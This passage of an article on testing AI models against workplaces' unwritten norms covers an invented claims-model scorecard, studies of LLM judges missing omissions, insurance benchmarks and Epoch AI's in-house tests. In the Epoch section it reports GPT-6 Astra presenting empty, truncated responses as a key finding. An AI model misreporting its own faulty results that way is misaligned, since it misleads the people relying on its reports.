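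Finally, practitioners review whole pieces of work, such as a finished claim file with its letters, without knowing whether a colleague or the model produced them. They note whether they would accept each one and what they would change. Reviewing whole pieces matters because a model may choose correctly between "pay" and "insist" in a short test but stop following the norm halfway through a long file. Reviewers can also object to anything, so this is the best chance of finding a norm that nobody thought to elicit.

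In the Remote Labor Index, people similarly compare an AI agent's finished work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's in 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index began.

Reviewers need to know which standard to apply. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI work from people who do the jobs in question. Fortune (2026) reports that in late 2025, models reached a "minimally sufficient" standard on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching a "superior" standard never exceeded 50%. A claims manager who hears only that adjusters "accepted" the model's files won't know which standard the adjusters applied.

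### A scorecard for a claims model

Here is an invented set of results for the claims model.

| Test | Cases | Right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims, new judges | 400 | 368 | 92% |
| Paired claims (50 pairs) | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| Exceptions | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Deciding fact missing | 40 | 21 | 53% |
| Blind review of whole files | 30 | 26 | 87% |
| All tests | 610 | 505 | 83% |

The model scored 83% overall and did best on new claims, which most resemble its future work, but it got both versions right in only 4 of the 50 pairs (8%). Tossing a coin for each claim would get both right in about a quarter of the pairs. The model paid 49 of the 50 straightforward claimants but also 45 of the 50 evasive ones, so it has mostly learned to pay for cheap items.

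This didn't show up in the results on the new claims because evasive claimants are rare. The model was right about 365 of the 372 straightforward claimants and 3 of the 28 evasive ones. Paying all 400 would have been right 93% of the time, slightly better than the model's 92%.

The missing-fact cases support the same diagnosis, that the model doesn't use information about the claimant's conduct. In 20 of them, the file omitted the item's value, and the model asked for it 19 times. In the other 20, the file omitted any account of the claimant's conduct, and the model asked about it only twice.

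Blind review could also easily have missed the fault, because 30 ordinary files would contain only about two evasive claimants. The sample is also small enough that 26 acceptances out of 30 are compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 70% to 95%. A developer should therefore report the five results separately and set a minimum for each, because a good average can hide a serious failure in one of them.

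### Omissions that LLM judges miss

Getting adjusters to judge all this is expensive, so developers are tempted to use an LLM judge. The paired claims don't need one, because the model's answer is either "pay" or "insist" and a simple program can compare it with the adjusters' answer. Letters and whole files have no answer key, and an LLM judge that hasn't been given the norm will probably grade them by the textbook. Putting the norm in the judge's instructions should help, but LLM judges have another weakness that better instructions may not fix.

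*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether such judges notice what is missing from a clinical note. Software now drafts these notes from recorded consultations, and in three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors. The researchers checked a set of notes against the transcripts and repaired them, then made 500 flawed copies that each differed from the repaired note by one fact. They removed a fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, from 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

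The eight judge designs varied in whether the judge had to check for completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged once or eight times. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the flawed note below the original in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omission, the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. In real use there is no perfect copy to compare with, and when judging single notes, the best score-giving design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones.

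Neither an automatic prompt optimiser nor changes to the instructions, answer format, number of votes or wording produced a usable detector. Most of these changes made the judge flag more notes of both kinds, or fewer of both. Fox and colleagues think this is because a missing fact, unlike an added one, leaves the judge no sentence to check.

Their remedy turns the search for gaps into a series of checks. A model lists the facts that the transcript establishes and then looks for each one in the note. One version does this in separate steps and the other in a single prompt with more room to reason. Applying the study's rates to 1,000 invented notes, 300 of which lack a fact, gives a sense of the improvement:

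| Method | Incomplete notes flagged (of 300) | Complete notes flagged (of 700) |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary scoring judge | 25 | 46 |
| List and check, separate steps | 74 | 19 |
| List and check, single prompt | 111 | 43 |

This is much better, but even the single prompt misses 189 of the 300. Both versions also fail when the note repeats the missing fact under another heading. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the stepwise version and the best ordinary judge had disagreed. Without knowing which had reached which verdict, the physician sided with the stepwise version every time. However, the physician was one of the paper's authors, and ten notes is a small sample. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which human reviewers also missed most errors. Physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages, though they caught omissions about as often as other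 errors.

Unwritten norms make the problem harder because many of them concern things a good practitioner would add. For example, adjusters might expect a letter asking for a receipt to mention that a bank statement is also acceptable. A model listing facts from the claimant's phone call would leave this out, because nothing in the call establishes it. Practitioners have to supply such items for the list, and the interviews are the obvious place to collect them.

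### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

Developers often use several LLM judges and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the rubric is unclear. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, October 2026) tested whether clarifying the rubric helps, using five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers split the rubrics for three datasets into 75 clauses, found the ones the judges disagreed on most, and had a language model rewrite 23 of them. As a control, the same model rewrote 23 other clauses chosen at random. The researchers used people's ratings only at the end, to check the results.

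On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but can handle more than two raters. Rewriting random clauses produced little of this gain, so choosing the disputed ones mattered. But the judges' ratings came no closer to the experts'. The rank correlation between the two changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

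On HealthBench and a set of chat conversations, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance. The judges' agreement with HealthBench's physicians fell slightly, but the drop was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The most likely explanation is that the new wording gave the judges a way to settle doubtful cases, but a language model had chosen it. Similarly, five judges might all accept that "handles the missing receipt appropriately" means asking for the receipt. Their agreement would then look like evidence that the claims model was wrong to pay an honest claimant.

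Han and Kim cite another method that deletes disputed clauses instead of rewriting them. This method raised agreement with people's labels on JudgmentBench, but it is risky for unwritten norms, since judges may disagree about a clause because it describes something they haven't learned. It would be safer to have practitioners rewrite the disputed clauses, and then compare the judges' grades with a fresh sample of practitioners' grades.

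### Two insurance benchmarks

Snorkel AI, the data company that recruited attorneys for JudgmentBench, built a test called UNDERWRITE with chartered underwriters, who help insurers decide which businesses to cover and on what terms. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented insurance company whose rules the model has to look up in guidelines and a database. The 300 tasks include deciding whether an applicant counts as a small business and which deductible to offer. A simulated underwriter answers the model's questions but gives no more than two facts per reply, so the model has to keep asking.

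The real underwriters accepted only 55% of the tasks at first. They pointed out that a task could suit one applicant and make no sense for another, which the developers hadn't anticipated. After revisions, they accepted 88%.

Thirteen models scored between 30% and about 90%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring highest. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The researchers had two models rate how surprising each correct answer was without access to the company's rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly all the least surprising tasks right but only 66% of the most surprising ones, while Sonnet 4.5 dropped only from 92% to 88%.

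In 58% to 66% of cases, two small OpenAI models recommended insurance products that the company didn't sell, all of them common elsewhere in the industry. A model that follows the general practice of a trade instead of its own firm's could make the same mistake with a ward's threshold or an office's attitude to receipts.

Dsouza and colleagues also ran the tasks up to four times and found that correctness dropped by roughly 20% when they required success on every attempt. A developer testing a norm should also repeat each case, because adjusters would soon stop relying on a model that followed the norm only some of the time.

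*InsLogicBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on insurance claims decisions. Its cases come from a formal model of argument that links the facts and policy clauses to a verdict. The models had particular difficulty with exception clauses and with checking for missing conditions, and they often reached the right decision without a precise justification. A developer who scores only the decision would miss that last failure. The verdicts rest on policy clauses, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model shares adjusters' unwritten standards, but a model that mishandles written exceptions is unlikely to do better with unwritten ones.

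### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI judges models by the standard it expects of its own staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its work, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model had one attempt without help and about as much context as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this still counts as failure, because somebody would have to find and fix the remaining faults.

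In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Two failures from the October round had different causes. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. The model seems to have missed a norm about what to leave out. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment in which it set the limit on response length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty responses as a key finding about the models. Researchers anywhere would call that a mistake, so it concerns general ability rather than Epoch's norms.

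### Telling a missing norm from a lack of ability

Writing the norm into the model's instructions and rerunning the failed cases will often show whether the model can't recognise the relevant conduct or hasn't learned to act on it. Suppose the claims model now gets both versions right in 41 of the 50 pairs, up from 4. It could already recognise evasive claimants but hadn't learned to treat them differently, so more paired training cases should help. If it still gets only 4 pairs right, it may be unable to recognise evasiveness, or the files may describe the claimant's conduct too vaguely.

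By this reasoning, most failures in UNDERWRITE and InsLogicBench concern general ability, because the models could already read the rules. The errors about products that the invented insurer didn't sell are a partial exception, since the models relied on general industry knowledge instead of local practice. Fable's cluttered chart is the clearest failure to follow an unwritten norm among these examples, though Epoch would have to give Fable explicit style rules to be sure.

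Many other tests of office work give the model the rules. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a task in which a model must decide whether leaked information counts as personal data under European privacy law, and the task's files include articles about the law. As with GDPval's detailed requests, a high score shows only that a model can apply a rule it has been given.

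Newer models are improving at following an organisation's rules over longer periods. The ORGWorld benchmark tests them in simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The top models look much more usable than the rest, but the scores don't distinguish forgetting a rule from never having learned it.

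### When to elicit again

A model can pass every test and be wrong a year later because the norm has changed. Militello's rule for neonatal nurses described three units in the 1990s, and nurses there may no longer follow it. Some changes are easy to notice: a hospital lowers its calling threshold, an ombudsman rules against an insurer, or new software makes a workaround unnecessary. Any of these is a reason for the developer to interview a few practitioners straight away about the affected norms, without repeating the whole project.

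Other changes are gradual, and a rise in how often staff override the model can signal them. If adjusters normally reverse about 20 of 400 decisions a month (5%), chance alone would rarely push the number above 30. A month with 35 is worth investigating, especially if the reversals share a cue. The increase may have nothing to do with norms, since a storm can bring in a different kind of claim.

To check whether the norm has changed, the developer can keep 50 of the original cases and ask practitioners to judge them again about every six months. If adjusters repeated 90% of their own answers after a few weeks but now match only 75% of the original answers, their standards have probably changed. New interviews can then focus on the cases where the answers differ. The developer should also replace some test cases each time, because later models may have trained on the old ones.

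A fall in overrides doesn't always mean that the model is following the norm better. Adjusters who see the model's recommendation first may stop questioning it, and new staff may learn the job partly from the model, so after a few years the office's judgment could come to match the model's. The people who judge the 50 cases should therefore not see the model's answers, and they should include some who work without the model, if the insurer still employs any.
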